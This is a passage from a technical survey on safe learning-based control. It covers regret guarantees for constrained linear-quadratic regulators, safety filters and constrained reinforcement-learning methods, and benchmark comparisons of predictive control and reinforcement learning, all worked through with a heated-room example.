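*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) covers systems of any dimension with bounded disturbances and hard limits on states and inputs. Its controller updates its policy repeatedly during a single run, whereas Dean and colleagues redesigned theirs once, after the experiment.

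The controller's input is a weighted sum of recent disturbances, which it estimates by subtracting the predicted state from the measured one. As in the method of Dean and colleagues, the state then depends linearly on the weights, and a quadratic program can find the best safe weights. The program tightens the limits to allow for model error, test inputs and disturbances too old to be in the sum.

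Each policy the program produces is safe if the controller uses it from the start, but switching from one safe policy to another can break a limit. In the room, one policy might cancel each disturbance an hour after it appears, which keeps the room within 0.4 degrees of its target. A second might wait two hours, which keeps it within 0.8 degrees. If the disturbances are −0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 degrees, and the controller switches from the first policy to the second just before the last disturbance, the room ends up 1.2 degrees too warm because both policies heat it to cancel the −0.4.

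Li and colleagues therefore change the policy slowly and tighten the limits a little further to cover the change. They assume that deviations die out on their own or under a known feedback controller, so the errors from each small change fade before many can accumulate. (In a perfectly insulated room without such feedback, they would not fade.)

The controller also has to choose a path from its old policy to the new one. New data can shift the estimated model as well as shrink its error bounds, so the new set of safe policies may not contain the old set, and a straight line between the two policies may pass through policies in neither set. The SafeTransit algorithm first moves to an intermediate policy in both sets, then to the new policy.

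### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

Li and colleagues divide the run into episodes, each twice as long as the last. Early in an episode of T steps, the controller adds test inputs of constant size for about T^(2/3) steps. It then refits the model and runs without tests for the rest of the episode.

For T = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, the 10,000 test steps lose about 10,000 in performance and leave an estimation error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Because losses at a limit are proportional to this error, the remaining 990,000 steps lose about another 10,000. The total loss would be higher with a longer experiment, because of the extra test steps, or with a shorter one, because of the larger estimation error.

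The controller loses less if it stops testing partway through the episode. If it tested throughout with inputs of size η, each step would lose about η from the margin for the tests and 1/(η√T) from the margin for the remaining error. The best η would be T^(−1/4), or 0.032 here, and the total loss would grow like T^(3/4). The unconstrained algorithms never stop testing and don't need to, because the loss from their tests is proportional to η² instead of η.

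The comparison controller is the best linear controller that satisfies the limits for every disturbance. The bound also holds against a well-known robust MPC method from 2005, because that method's long-run cost equals that of a fixed safe linear controller. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers only starting states close to the target, whereas the MPC method can also start further away.

The theorem has large constants. For 10 states and 3 inputs, each with an upper and a lower limit, the factor in the bound that depends on these numbers is about 19,000, compared with 9.5 in Simchowitz and Foster's unconstrained rate. The T^(2/3) result therefore shows that the average loss eventually disappears, but it isn't useful for predicting the loss over a million steps.

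### How a limit can speed up learning

Schiffer and Janson reached √T for systems with one state and one input by using information that the limit itself provides. Under u = −Kx, the expected next state is (a − bK)x, so the data reveal only the combination a − bK. When the room is more than 0.822 degrees too warm, however, the truncated controller applies u = 0.6 − x. The expected next state is then

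ax + b(0.6 − x) = (a − b)x + 0.6b,

which is a different combination of a and b. The two together determine both numbers without any test inputs.

The two rooms that look identical under u = −0.27x respond differently to the truncated controller, which applies −0.4 when the temperature is 1 degree too warm. The expected next temperature is then 0.6 degrees above the target in the room with a = 1 and b = 1, but 0.665 degrees above it in the room with a = 0.865 and b = 0.5. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.23, so after about 50 such hours the difference is twice its standard error.

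Schiffer and Janson call this effect "free exploration" in their 2024 paper. If corrections occur in a fixed share of the steps, the error after t steps is of order 1/√t. The loss at each step is still proportional to the error, and the sum of 1/√t over T steps is about 2√T, so the total loss is of order √T. Faster learning makes up for the greater loss that errors cause at a limit.

The 2024 paper's proof of √T regret relies on frequent corrections. It requires that a single disturbance can carry the state from one bound on the forecast past the point where the controller must correct at the other. In the room, this would take disturbances of about 0.6 + 0.822 = 1.42 degrees, far more than the actual 0.4. Gaussian noise meets the condition because it is unbounded. For other noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the paper proves T^(2/3) regret.

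Schiffer and Janson's 2025 paper removes this condition for truncated linear controllers. Its algorithm first runs random tests around a known safe controller for about √T steps, which reduces the error to about T^(−1/4). It then checks whether the noise is large enough for the limit to matter.

- If the limit rarely matters, the algorithm uses the unconstrained regulator and corrects it when necessary. Corrections occur in at most about T^(−1/4) of the steps and cost about T^(−1/4) each. For a million steps, this is 1,000,000 × 0.032 × 0.032, or about 1,000.
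- If the limit matters regularly, the algorithm refits the model in rounds of doubling length and uses the best truncated controller for the current estimate. It adjusts each input so that the forecast stays within bounds for every model within the error bounds.

With a forecast limit of 0.6 degrees and the LQR gain, the regulator never needs correcting if disturbances stay below about 0.22 degrees. If disturbances can be as large as 0.4 degrees, the room can reach the correction threshold of 0.822 degrees, so the second case applies once the run is long enough. Corrections are rare because the threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations from the target. They still make up a fixed share of a long run, which satisfies the theorem's condition, but the constant in front of √T may be large.

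The √T result has a better rate than that of Li and colleagues and a stronger comparison controller, since the truncated class includes every safe linear controller. Its main limitation is that it applies only to systems with one state and one input. The algorithm also requires, in advance, the value of T, ranges for a and b, and a controller that keeps the forecast within bounds with some margin.

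### Chance constraints as limits on covariance

Hutchinson and colleagues reached √T in any number of dimensions by replacing hard limits with chance constraints under Gaussian noise. Stack the state and input into one vector z, and let a limit be α'z ≤ β with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is below one half. In the long run, z is Gaussian under a fixed linear controller, with mean zero and some covariance matrix Σ, so α'z is Gaussian with variance α'Σα. The probability that it stays below β is at least 1 − δ exactly when

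√(α'Σα) ≤ β/q,

where q is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. Squaring both sides gives

α'Σα ≤ β²/q².

The left side is a sum of the entries of Σ weighted by products of the entries of α, so the limit is linear in Σ. The earlier 99.9% constraint on the room allows 0.05% on each side, so q is 3.29 and the limit on the average x² is 0.0924.

The average cost is also a weighted sum of the entries of Σ, and the dynamics give a linear equation. In the room, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and in the long run the average x² must be the same before and after each step. This requires

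2E[xu] + E[u²] + σ² = 0.

When the dynamics are known, these pieces form the convex program from the earlier section. It is called a semidefinite program because its unknown is a covariance matrix, which must be positive semidefinite.

### An optimistic choice, scaled back

When the dynamics are unknown, Hutchinson and colleagues first drive the system with random inputs to get an initial estimate. They then choose a covariance in two stages.

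The first stage is optimistic. The program replaces the equation for the dynamics with a looser inequality, which has more slack when the data are less informative about the states and inputs that a candidate covariance would produce. With high probability, this admits every covariance the true system could have, so the cost of the chosen one is no higher than the best achievable. If the cost estimate is too low, using the policy produces data that correct it. But the optimistic policy might break the limits on the real system.

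The second stage starts from a controller already known to be safe and moves as far towards the optimistic covariance as the limits allow. It requires the average x², plus a margin for uncertainty, to stay within the limit. Say that the optimistic choice in the room has an average x² of 0.0924 and needs a margin of 0.010, while the known safe controller has a gain of 0.5, an average x² of 0.0711 and a margin of 0.002. If φ is the weight on the optimistic choice, then

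φ × 0.1024 + (1 − φ) × 0.0731 ≤ 0.0924,

so φ can be at most about 0.66. As data accumulate, the margins shrink and φ approaches 1.

The calculation is simple because the limit is linear in the covariance. If the optimistic covariance corresponds to a gain of 0.35, mixing the covariances gives a gain of 0.39 and adds a small random test input with a standard deviation of 0.02.

As in the work of Li and colleagues, the controller cannot switch to a new policy at once, because the current state still reflects the old one. It shifts its target covariance by a fraction of about 1/√T per step, and it computes a new policy only when it has gained substantially more information. It also leaves the most recent measurements out of its estimates. The constraint formula requires the state to be exactly Gaussian, which it would not be if the policy depended on the latest disturbances.

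The resulting controller satisfies each chance constraint at every step. Over a long enough run of T steps, its regret relative to the best stable linear controller that meets the same constraints is of order √T with high probability. A 99.9% chance constraint still allows an average of 1,000 violations in a million hourly steps, so the result doesn't help a system for which one violation is a disaster.

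### How the results compare

| Work | States and inputs | Noise | Limit | Comparison controller | Prior knowledge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simchowitz and Foster | Many | Gaussian | None | Best linear | A stabilising controller | √T |
| Li and colleagues | Many | Bounded | Hard, on states and inputs | Best safe linear | A small set of possible models that one controller can stabilise | T^(2/3) |
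| Schiffer and Janson, 2024 | One of each | Tails no heavier than Gaussian | Expected next state | Best in a general truncated class | Ranges for a and b, and a safe initial controller | T^(2/3), or √T with large noise |
| Schiffer and Janson, 2025 | One of each | Tails no heavier than Gaussian | Expected next state | Best truncated linear | The same as in 2024 | √T |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Many | Gaussian | Chance, on states and inputs | Best linear under the same limits | A stable controller that meets the limits with room to spare, and a bound on the size of A and B | √T |

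All five papers, including the two with "reinforcement learning" in their titles, estimate the dynamics by least squares and compute a controller from the estimates, so none of the rates depends on model-free learning.

The guarantees also leave a small chance that the state will violate a hard limit. Li and colleagues' method guarantees that the state stays within its limits under every permitted disturbance only if the true model lies within the error bounds computed from the data. The designer chooses the probability that it does.

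### What remains unproved

None of these papers proves √T regret under hard limits in many dimensions. Truncation doesn't extend easily beyond one dimension, because systems with momentum often cannot return within bounds in one step. Hutchinson and colleagues avoid this problem by using chance constraints, but their proof holds only if the state is Gaussian. They suggest extending it to other noise distributions, and they leave open whether simple certainty equivalence would also achieve √T regret under constraints.

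Regret also depends on which controller the learner is compared with. A learner can have low regret against the best safe linear controller and still perform much worse than the best safe controller of any kind. Schiffer and Janson write that whether a learner can achieve even T^(2/3) regret against the latter is an open question.

Adaptive MPC, which engineers would be more likely to use, also has little theory of this kind. Li and colleagues note that most such methods guarantee that the limits hold but do not bound the performance lost over a finite run compared with control using a known model. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) states that active learning in MPC relies largely on heuristics and lacks strong guarantees of exploration.

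### When safe experiments run out

All the positive results above assume that the controller can keep learning safely for as long as it runs. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, proves that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to T, whatever the algorithm.

His simplest example is a device that earns a reward equal to its command u, up to a maximum of 1. A healthy device can run at full power forever, but each command to a worn one uses up θu² of a heat budget that never recovers. The controller's only information about which device it is running is a noisy measurement of θu.

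Let the budget, θ and the noise variance all equal 1. To stay safe in case the device is worn, the controller must keep the sum of u² below 1 until it has good evidence that the device is healthy. The information it gains is proportional to the same sum, so it can collect at most 0.5 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit), however it spreads its commands over time. For T = 1 million steps and the violation risk of 1/T² that Saligrama allows, reliable evidence would take about 27 nats. A longer run doesn't help, because the evidence required grows with T while the limit stays at 0.5 nats.

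A controller given the information that the device is healthy would get a reward of 1,000,000, and one that always guarded against wear would get 1,000. Saligrama's bound implies that if the device is healthy, every safe learner's reward is at least 303,000 lower than the first controller's.

He proves a similar result for a linear system with a quadratic cost. One direction of the input uses up a finite safety margin, and the controller doesn't know which direction it is. To use the input that the regulator would choose, the controller needs evidence that it cannot safely collect in advance.

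This doesn't contradict the √T theorems, because the room's safety margin is available again every hour. A test input of 0.1 uses some of the current hour's margin but none of the next hour's, so the controller can keep repeating the test. Saligrama proves that regret of order √(T log T) is possible when safe experiments are repeatable, remain informative and return the system to a common state from which it can continue. In his braking example, full braking is safe and also lets the controller learn how well the brakes work.

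## How can a reinforcement-learning policy be kept within bounds?

The learning controllers in the previous section fit a model and compute a policy from it, so the limits enter the calculation directly. Model-free reinforcement learning has no such calculation, so the designer has to add the limits, either to the training or to the controller around the policy. The methods for doing this differ in what they guarantee and when the guarantee holds.

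| Method | During training | After training | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for violations | No guarantee | Violations wherever they pay | The size of the penalty |
| Average budget | No guarantee | Average cost near or below the budget, if training succeeds | A cost signal and a budget |
| Learned limit at every state | No guarantee | Few violations in tests | A measure of violation at each state |
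| Safety filter | Limit holds | Limit holds | A model with error bounds and a safe starting state |
| Policy with built-in limits | Limit holds | Limit holds | A model, and usually a safe controller |

### Penalties

The simplest method adds a penalty to the policy's cost for every step spent out of bounds. Suppose the insulated room has no disturbances and starts 2 degrees too warm, and every later temperature must be within 0.6 degrees of the target. By the regulator's surcharge formula, cooling the room to 0.6 degrees above the target in one hour adds 10.1 to the cost of the regulator's own path. Cooling it to 1.24 degrees above the target in the first hour and to 0.6 in the second adds only 1.9, but leaves the room out of bounds for an hour. With a fixed penalty for each such hour, breaking the limit gives a lower total cost whenever the penalty is below 8.2.

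That threshold depends on the starting state. It is 0.23 from 1 degree and 25.7 from 3 degrees. A designer with a model can compute the penalty needed for the worst expected state, as in MPC with soft limits, but a designer without one has to guess.

Guessing too high a penalty raises the running cost. Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.23 degrees, and each hour spent more than 1 degree off target is penalized by a million. No controller can rule out such hours, so the best linear controller makes them as rare as possible. Its gain is almost 1, and its running cost is nearly three times that of LQR.

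Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, study a class of deterministic problems in which the optimal penalised cost converges to the optimal constrained cost as the penalty grows. They note that this result concerns costs, and that a finite penalty still permits the state to leave its bounds. Large penalties also make the computation harder, because the cost-to-go can become very steep. Their error bound requires a grid that gets finer in proportion to the penalty.

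### Budgets for the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process separates the reward from a second signal, the constraint cost, and requires the expected total of that cost over an episode to stay within a budget d. The Lagrangian method maximises

reward − λ(constraint cost − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ as it learns. After measuring the average cost C of some episodes under the current policy, it sets

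λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 40 raises λ by 0.15, and an average of 20 lowers it by 0.05. The multiplier is therefore a penalty that the algorithm tunes from experience. It reacts late, because it accumulates past errors, so the cost tends to swing above and below the budget. PID versions reduce the swings by also responding to the present error and its trend.

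For a linear system, the multiplier has a familiar effect. Li and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Actor–Critic Learning for Risk-Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulation*, limit how much the state cost x'Qx varies around its one-step prediction, averaged over time. With a multiplier μ and a disturbance covariance W, the learner faces an ordinary quadratic cost with the state weight

Q + 4μQWQ.

In the room, where q = 1 and the disturbance has a variance of 0.0533, this weight is 1 + 0.213μ. At μ = 7.8 it reaches 2.67, which gives a gain of 0.4, the smallest safe gain for disturbances of up to 0.4 degrees. The algorithm finds from data the kind of heavier weight an engineer might set by hand, and its policy is just as rigid. Li and Malikopoulos prove that it converges with probability one without a model. The algorithm limits average variability, so under Gaussian noise the state will still eventually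 leave any fixed band.

Trust-region methods restrict each update to policies close to the current one, because data gathered under one policy are a poor guide to very different policies. The best-known constrained version is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. CPO chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among nearby policies whose estimated cost is within a set limit. If no nearby policy is within the limit, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as much as possible.

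This recovery step can trap a policy when the budget is zero, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show in *SB-TRPO*. In their example, an agent earns a reward by moving to a second state, where one action is safe and the other is risky. The best policy moves there and takes the safe action. An untrained policy sometimes takes the risky one, so moving there more often would raise its expected cost. CPO therefore never increases the probability of moving to the second state.

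An alternative, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction (75% in the main experiments), which leaves room to improve the reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version provably reaches the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

A policy that meets its cost budget on average can still exceed it in many episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured this in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with constraint costs, on a task where a car had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The budget was 25 per episode. A policy trained to keep its average cost within the budget had a mean cost of 24.4, but it exceeded the budget in 36% of episodes, and those episodes had an average cost of 46. The other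 episodes averaged about 12, which brought the mean under the budget.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit the expected excess rather than the average. The expected excess is the average of max(C − d, 0), where C is now the cost of a single episode, so episodes under budget no longer offset those over it. The policy also receives its remaining budget as an input, so it can act more cautiously as the budget runs out, and an operator can change the budget without retraining. The share of episodes over budget fell to 9.4%, while the return (the total reward per episode) fell only from 34.0 to 33.3. A version trained only for that budget exceeded it in 0.7% of episodes and had a return of 30.1.

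### Limits at every state

A limit on the expected value of a state has the same problem, because time spent safely inside the limit can offset violations. Suppose a policy spends half its time 3 units inside the limit and half 1 unit outside. On average it is 1 unit inside, so it satisfies the constraint. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) therefore average only the size of the violations and count safe states as zero. The average in this example is then 0.5, and it can reach zero only if the policy violates the limit with probability zero.

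If the constraint cost is never negative, a budget of exactly zero has the same effect. Wagner and colleagues use this to rewrite a problem with hard limits as a constrained Markov decision process, so that standard methods apply. But a learner sees only a finite number of episodes, and even 1,000 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 0.3%. A zero budget also makes the outcome of the Lagrangian method depend heavily on the starting value of λ, because the measured cost can never fall below the budget, so λ can rise but never fall.

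A zero budget also does not prevent violations during training, because a model-free learner finds out which actions are unsafe by taking them. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting, and consider only the finished policy.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks every input before it reaches the system, so it can enforce limits even while the policy is untrained. One common design uses a control barrier function. In the discrete-time form that Zhang and colleagues use, a simple barrier lets the distance to the limit shrink by at most a chosen fraction α at each step. For the room, with a limit of 1 degree and disturbances of up to 0.4, the condition on the warm side gives the quadratic program

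minimise (u − v)² subject to 1 − (x + u + 0.4) ≥ (1 − α)(1 − x),

where v is the policy's input and u is the input the filter applies.

Suppose α = 0.5, the room is 0.6 degrees too warm, and the policy chooses v = −0.1. The distance to the limit is 0.4, so at least 0.2 must remain after the worst disturbance. This requires 0.6 + u + 0.4 ≤ 0.8, or u ≤ −0.2. The filter applies −0.2, the permitted input closest to −0.1. It would leave an input of −0.3 unchanged.

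In *State Feedback Controllers with Operational Constraints*, Lavretsky (2025) derives a closed-form expression for the smallest correction to the control input that keeps a continuous-time linear system with several inputs within its limits. His method also covers limits on quantities such as position, which the input affects only through speed. It requires the system matrices A and B.

The correction in the room was more cautious than necessary. With an input of −0.1, the temperature would have been at most 0.9 degrees too warm after an hour, and the controller could still have cooled the room in time. As α approaches 1, the filter intervenes only when the next temperature could exceed the limit, as the truncated linear controller does. Smaller values of α make the filter intervene earlier.

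A barrier is valid only if some available input can always satisfy its condition, so a barrier for a car must account for braking distance. Zhang and colleagues note that in discrete time the condition may be nonlinear in the input, which can make the optimisation problem hard to solve. A filter that minimises only the current correction can cause a deadlock, in which the system stays safe but stops making progress.

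Predictive filters use a backup plan instead of an explicit barrier. The filter accepts an input only if it predicts that the system can apply it once and then follow the backup plan without violating the constraints. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a wall at 12 metres per second, and the policy always holds the car's speed constant. The filter acts every half second, and its backup plan is full braking, which takes 12 metres. Holding the speed for half a second would leave 14 metres, so the filter accepts. Holding it for another half second would leave only 8 metres, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 2 metres from the wall. The filter can always fall back on the last accepted plan, as with recursive feasibility in MPC.

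### Model errors and learned filters

Both designs need a model that predicts the next state, a bound on the disturbance, and a starting state from which safe control is possible. If the true b in the room is 0.8 instead of the assumed 1, the barrier filter can fail. With the disturbance at its maximum and a policy that never cools enough by itself, the room drifts to 1.2 degrees too warm. As with the learning controllers in the previous section, adding a margin for model error restores the guarantee only if the true model lies within the assumed range. The margin also makes the filter intervene more often.

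When the model is unknown, a neural network can learn the barrier. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic system, the worst value the limited quantity will take under a given policy is a valid barrier. For a braking car, this is its closest future distance to the wall, which cannot shrink while the car keeps braking as planned. The network can learn this value from trials without a model of the dynamics. Their method achieved safety rates near 100% in simulated tasks with several agents. The proof covers the exact value, but the network only approximates it, so the measured rates do not guarantee safety.

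In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues compared the two kinds of check on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. They first trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated the proposed input followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the input only if the simulated car stopped safely. In five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter. These counts cover the training of the task policy, not the earlier training of the fallback policy.

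### Building the limit into the policy

Another option is to choose a form of policy that respects the limits whatever its parameters are. According to Reiter and colleagues, the most common way of combining MPC with reinforcement learning puts the MPC inside the policy. The learner can then adjust parameters such as the terminal cost or the weights, while the optimisation still enforces the limits.

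Suppose the learner tunes the effort weight r of the room's controller, which plans one hour ahead and must keep the expected temperature within 0.6 degrees of the target. When the room is 1 degree too warm, r = 1 gives an input of −0.618. With r = 10 or r = 100, the regulator's input would be too weak to meet the limit, so the controller applies −0.4. A poor choice of r raises the cost but cannot break the limit, as long as the model is right.

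*Approximate Dynamic Programming For Linear Systems with State and Input Constraints* (Chakrabarty, Quirynen and colleagues, 2019) also uses invariant sets to update a policy so that the constraints hold at all times. The method works from data and converges to the LQR-optimal policy. This is the right policy to converge to when there are no persistent disturbances, because the constraints eventually stop affecting the control.

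*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues, 2025) splits the control input in two. A fixed base controller keeps the state in an invariant set despite disturbances and any additional input up to a given size. A neural network supplies that additional input. Its training needs no safety constraints, and the limits hold even if training stops early.

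The room shows the trade-off between the two parts. To the base controller, the network's input is one more disturbance, so a base gain K of up to 1 can tolerate additional inputs of up to K − 0.4:

| Base gain | Largest additional input |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 |

At a gain of 1, the base controller cancels the whole deviation and the network can choose any expected temperature within 0.6 degrees of the target, so it could learn to reproduce the truncated linear controller. Ravasio and colleagues warn that in larger systems, allowing the network too much input can shrink the invariant set until it is useless. They tested the method on a simulated chemical process that neutralises acidity, using a plant model they assume is correct apart from bounded disturbances.

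*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) also starts from a safe controller and adds a network whose output is initially zero. The method computes an ordinary learning update, then replaces it with the closest one that is safe according to its estimates. If each update preserves safety, every policy in the sequence is safe. The estimates depend on an assumed bound on how sharply the safety measures curve as the network's weights change, and the algorithm has to infer this bound from samples. It also checks safety only on a selected set of scenarios, so the guarantee is weaker outside that set.

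### Violation rates and returns in benchmarks

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Safety Gymnasium's tasks set a budget for the expected total cost, usually 25. A policy can therefore pass the standard test while violating the safety constraint in every episode. For a stricter test, Wagner and colleagues set the budget to zero, trained each method for 20 million steps in five runs, and counted the episodes without any violation. The table gives results for two tasks at the second difficulty level. In Car Circle, a car circles within boundaries, and in Car Goal, it drives to goals among hazards.

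| Method | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: return | Car Goal: episodes without violation | Car Goal: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 66% | 2.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 8.7 | 45% | 2.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 82% | −0.89 |
| CUP | 75% | 9.6 | 15% | 6.1 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 0.56 | 89% | −2.1 |

PPO and TRPO are standard model-free methods that limit the size of each update. CUP corrects each update to meet the cost limit, and C-TRPO is a variant of CPO whose trust regions contain only safe policies. On Car Goal, the safest method in the table still violated the limit in one episode out of nine and had the lowest return.

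In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on a new benchmark that speeds up simulation with graphics processors. They tested seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three difficulty levels, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The last column shows on how many of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty each method had the highest return among the safe methods.

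| Method | Treatment of the limit | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | Multiplier with PID updates | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
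| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternating reward and cost steps | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

The fixed penalty worked on most of the easy tasks and failed on most of the hard ones. This fits the calculation for the room, where the necessary penalty depended on the situation. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget most reliably but rarely had the best return.

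These rankings are sensitive to the set-up. On one task, reducing one PPO setting that limits update size raised the returns of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake FOCOPS. Using five runs instead of three narrowed the 95% confidence interval from about 40% either side of the mean to about 22%. Camera images made the tasks much harder. On five of the eight, none of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tried, including unconstrained PPO, learned a useful policy from images.

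### Too cautious, or still unsafe

Wagner and colleagues argue that existing model-free methods either violate strict limits or become so cautious that they barely perform their task. Their results support this. CPO avoided violations in most Car Goal episodes but had a negative return, while CUP had a high return but violated the limit in 85% of episodes. SB-TRPO is a compromise between the two. When they set the return of every episode with a violation to zero, SB-TRPO averaged 1.4 on Car Goal and PPO-Lagrangian averaged 1.2, a difference well within the variation between runs.

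Raising the budget from zero to 15 made the existing methods much less safe on the easier tasks without earning them much more reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly and their safety fell. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining violations to difficulties that all the methods share, such as rare cost signals and noisy estimates. They recommend using SB-TRPO with a safeguard at deployment.

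Moghimi and Ávila Pires argue that stricter constraints can improve performance even when the test measures only average cost, but on their car task the stricter constraint reduced the return. Their policy with a limit on excess cost had a return of 33.3, while a plain Lagrangian version of the same learner, with an ordinary average budget, reached 36.7 at a mean cost of 19.2. The best earlier methods they found that met the budget had returns of 29.1 with a model and 22.1 without one, so the improvement over those methods came from other parts of the design.

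Oh and colleagues reply that safety need not reduce final performance. They consider a perfect filter, which changes an input only if it could take the system out of the largest set of states where safe control remains possible. The filter allows every safe input and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so it permits exactly the safe policies, including the best one. They prove that a learning algorithm that converges to the optimum without the filter also does so with it. In their experiments, the filtered policies matched or exceeded the final returns of CPO and of an unfiltered method whose episodes ended at the first violation.

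The hard part is obtaining the filter. A barrier with α = 0.5 was already stricter than necessary in the room, and a stricter filter can exclude the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues note that computing the largest safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. In their violation-free runs, a simulator predicted the outcome of each input, the obstacles did not move, and the car was safe once it stopped. A real system needs a model accurate enough to replace the simulator, and with such a model, MPC may be able to perform the whole task.

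## Which does better on the same task, predictive control or reinforcement learning?

In most published comparisons with an accurate model, model predictive control (MPC) does somewhat better than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has done better where the model was poor or where a planner could not easily optimize the real goal. This evidence is limited because few studies give both methods the same information and the same amount of tuning.

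### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose a team tests a learned controller on the insulated room, with one-degree disturbances and an effort weight of r = 10. The learner settles on a gain of 0.4, which gives an average cost of 4.06 per hour. A linear-quadratic regulator designed for r = 10 has an average cost of 3.70, and no controller can do better. But the team compares the learner with a regulator designed for r = 1. That regulator has a gain of 0.618 and an average cost of 5.64 at r = 10, so learning appears to cut the cost by 28%.

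Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found similar mismatches in research on quadrotors (four-rotor drones). Learned policies often had three advantages over classical controllers: they trained on the test's objective, they trained on the same kind of flight path, and they knew where the path would go next. Four earlier papers had compared a learned policy with a geometric controller, which uses a fixed formula to turn tracking errors into thrust and turning forces. According to Kunapuli and colleagues, none had tuned the geometric controller for the test's objective or on similar paths.

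In their own comparison, an automatic search chose the geometric controller's eight gains, using the same reward and the same kind of path as the policy's training. Both controllers also received the next ten points of the path. Over 1,000 simulated flights, with a maximum reward of 15, the learned policy averaged 14.2 and the geometric controller 13.4. With an arm attached to the drone, the policy averaged 13.6 and the geometric controller 13.8. Geometric control does not optimise a plan at each step, so this was not a test of MPC, but the same mismatches can distort a comparison with MPC.

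A fair comparison also requires that both methods have comparable knowledge of the system. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator has in effect had a perfect model, so the MPC controller should have an accurate one too. The comparison must count constraint violations as well as cost, because a controller can cut heating costs by letting the house get too cold.

Brunke and colleagues built *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of simulated systems for comparing control methods. The systems are a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor that moves in one or two dimensions. The task is either to hold steady or to follow a path. Controllers can query the equations of motion and the limits, so model-based and model-free methods can run on the same system. Researchers can also apply repeatable disturbances to the inputs, the measurements and the system's mass and inertia, then compare performance,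 safety and the amount of data each method needed.

### Drone racing

In a drone race, a quadrotor must fly through a series of gates in the shortest possible time. The gates limit the state, since a drone that strays too far from the opening misses the gate or hits its frame. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared three controllers on a track designed by a professional pilot:

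- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it moment by moment.
- Contouring control uses MPC to follow a path but chooses its own timing, trading progress along the path against distance from it.
- The reinforcement-learning policy is a small neural network that trained in simulation and earned rewards for getting closer to the next gate.

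All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. The first test used a simulator based on this model, with random changes to thrust and drag. The second used a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics. Both simulators included a 40-millisecond delay, and each controller started from 50 random positions. The third test used a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
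|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% success | 5.14 s, 100% success |
| Realistic simulator | 0% success | 5.34 s, 20% success | 5.26 s, 100% success |
| Real drone | 0% success | 5.54 s, 50% success | 5.35 s, 85% success |

In the simple simulator, trajectory tracking had the fastest laps but completed fewer than half of its flights. The fastest possible flight always uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for correcting errors. On the real drone, the tracking controller crashed immediately after launch.

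Earlier work had made both MPC methods fly reliably by slowing them down. With a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it at the track. The learned policy was 13% faster than trajectory tracking and 8% faster than contouring control, but it failed in 15% of its real flights. A team that needed to avoid crashes would have had good reason to choose trajectory tracking.

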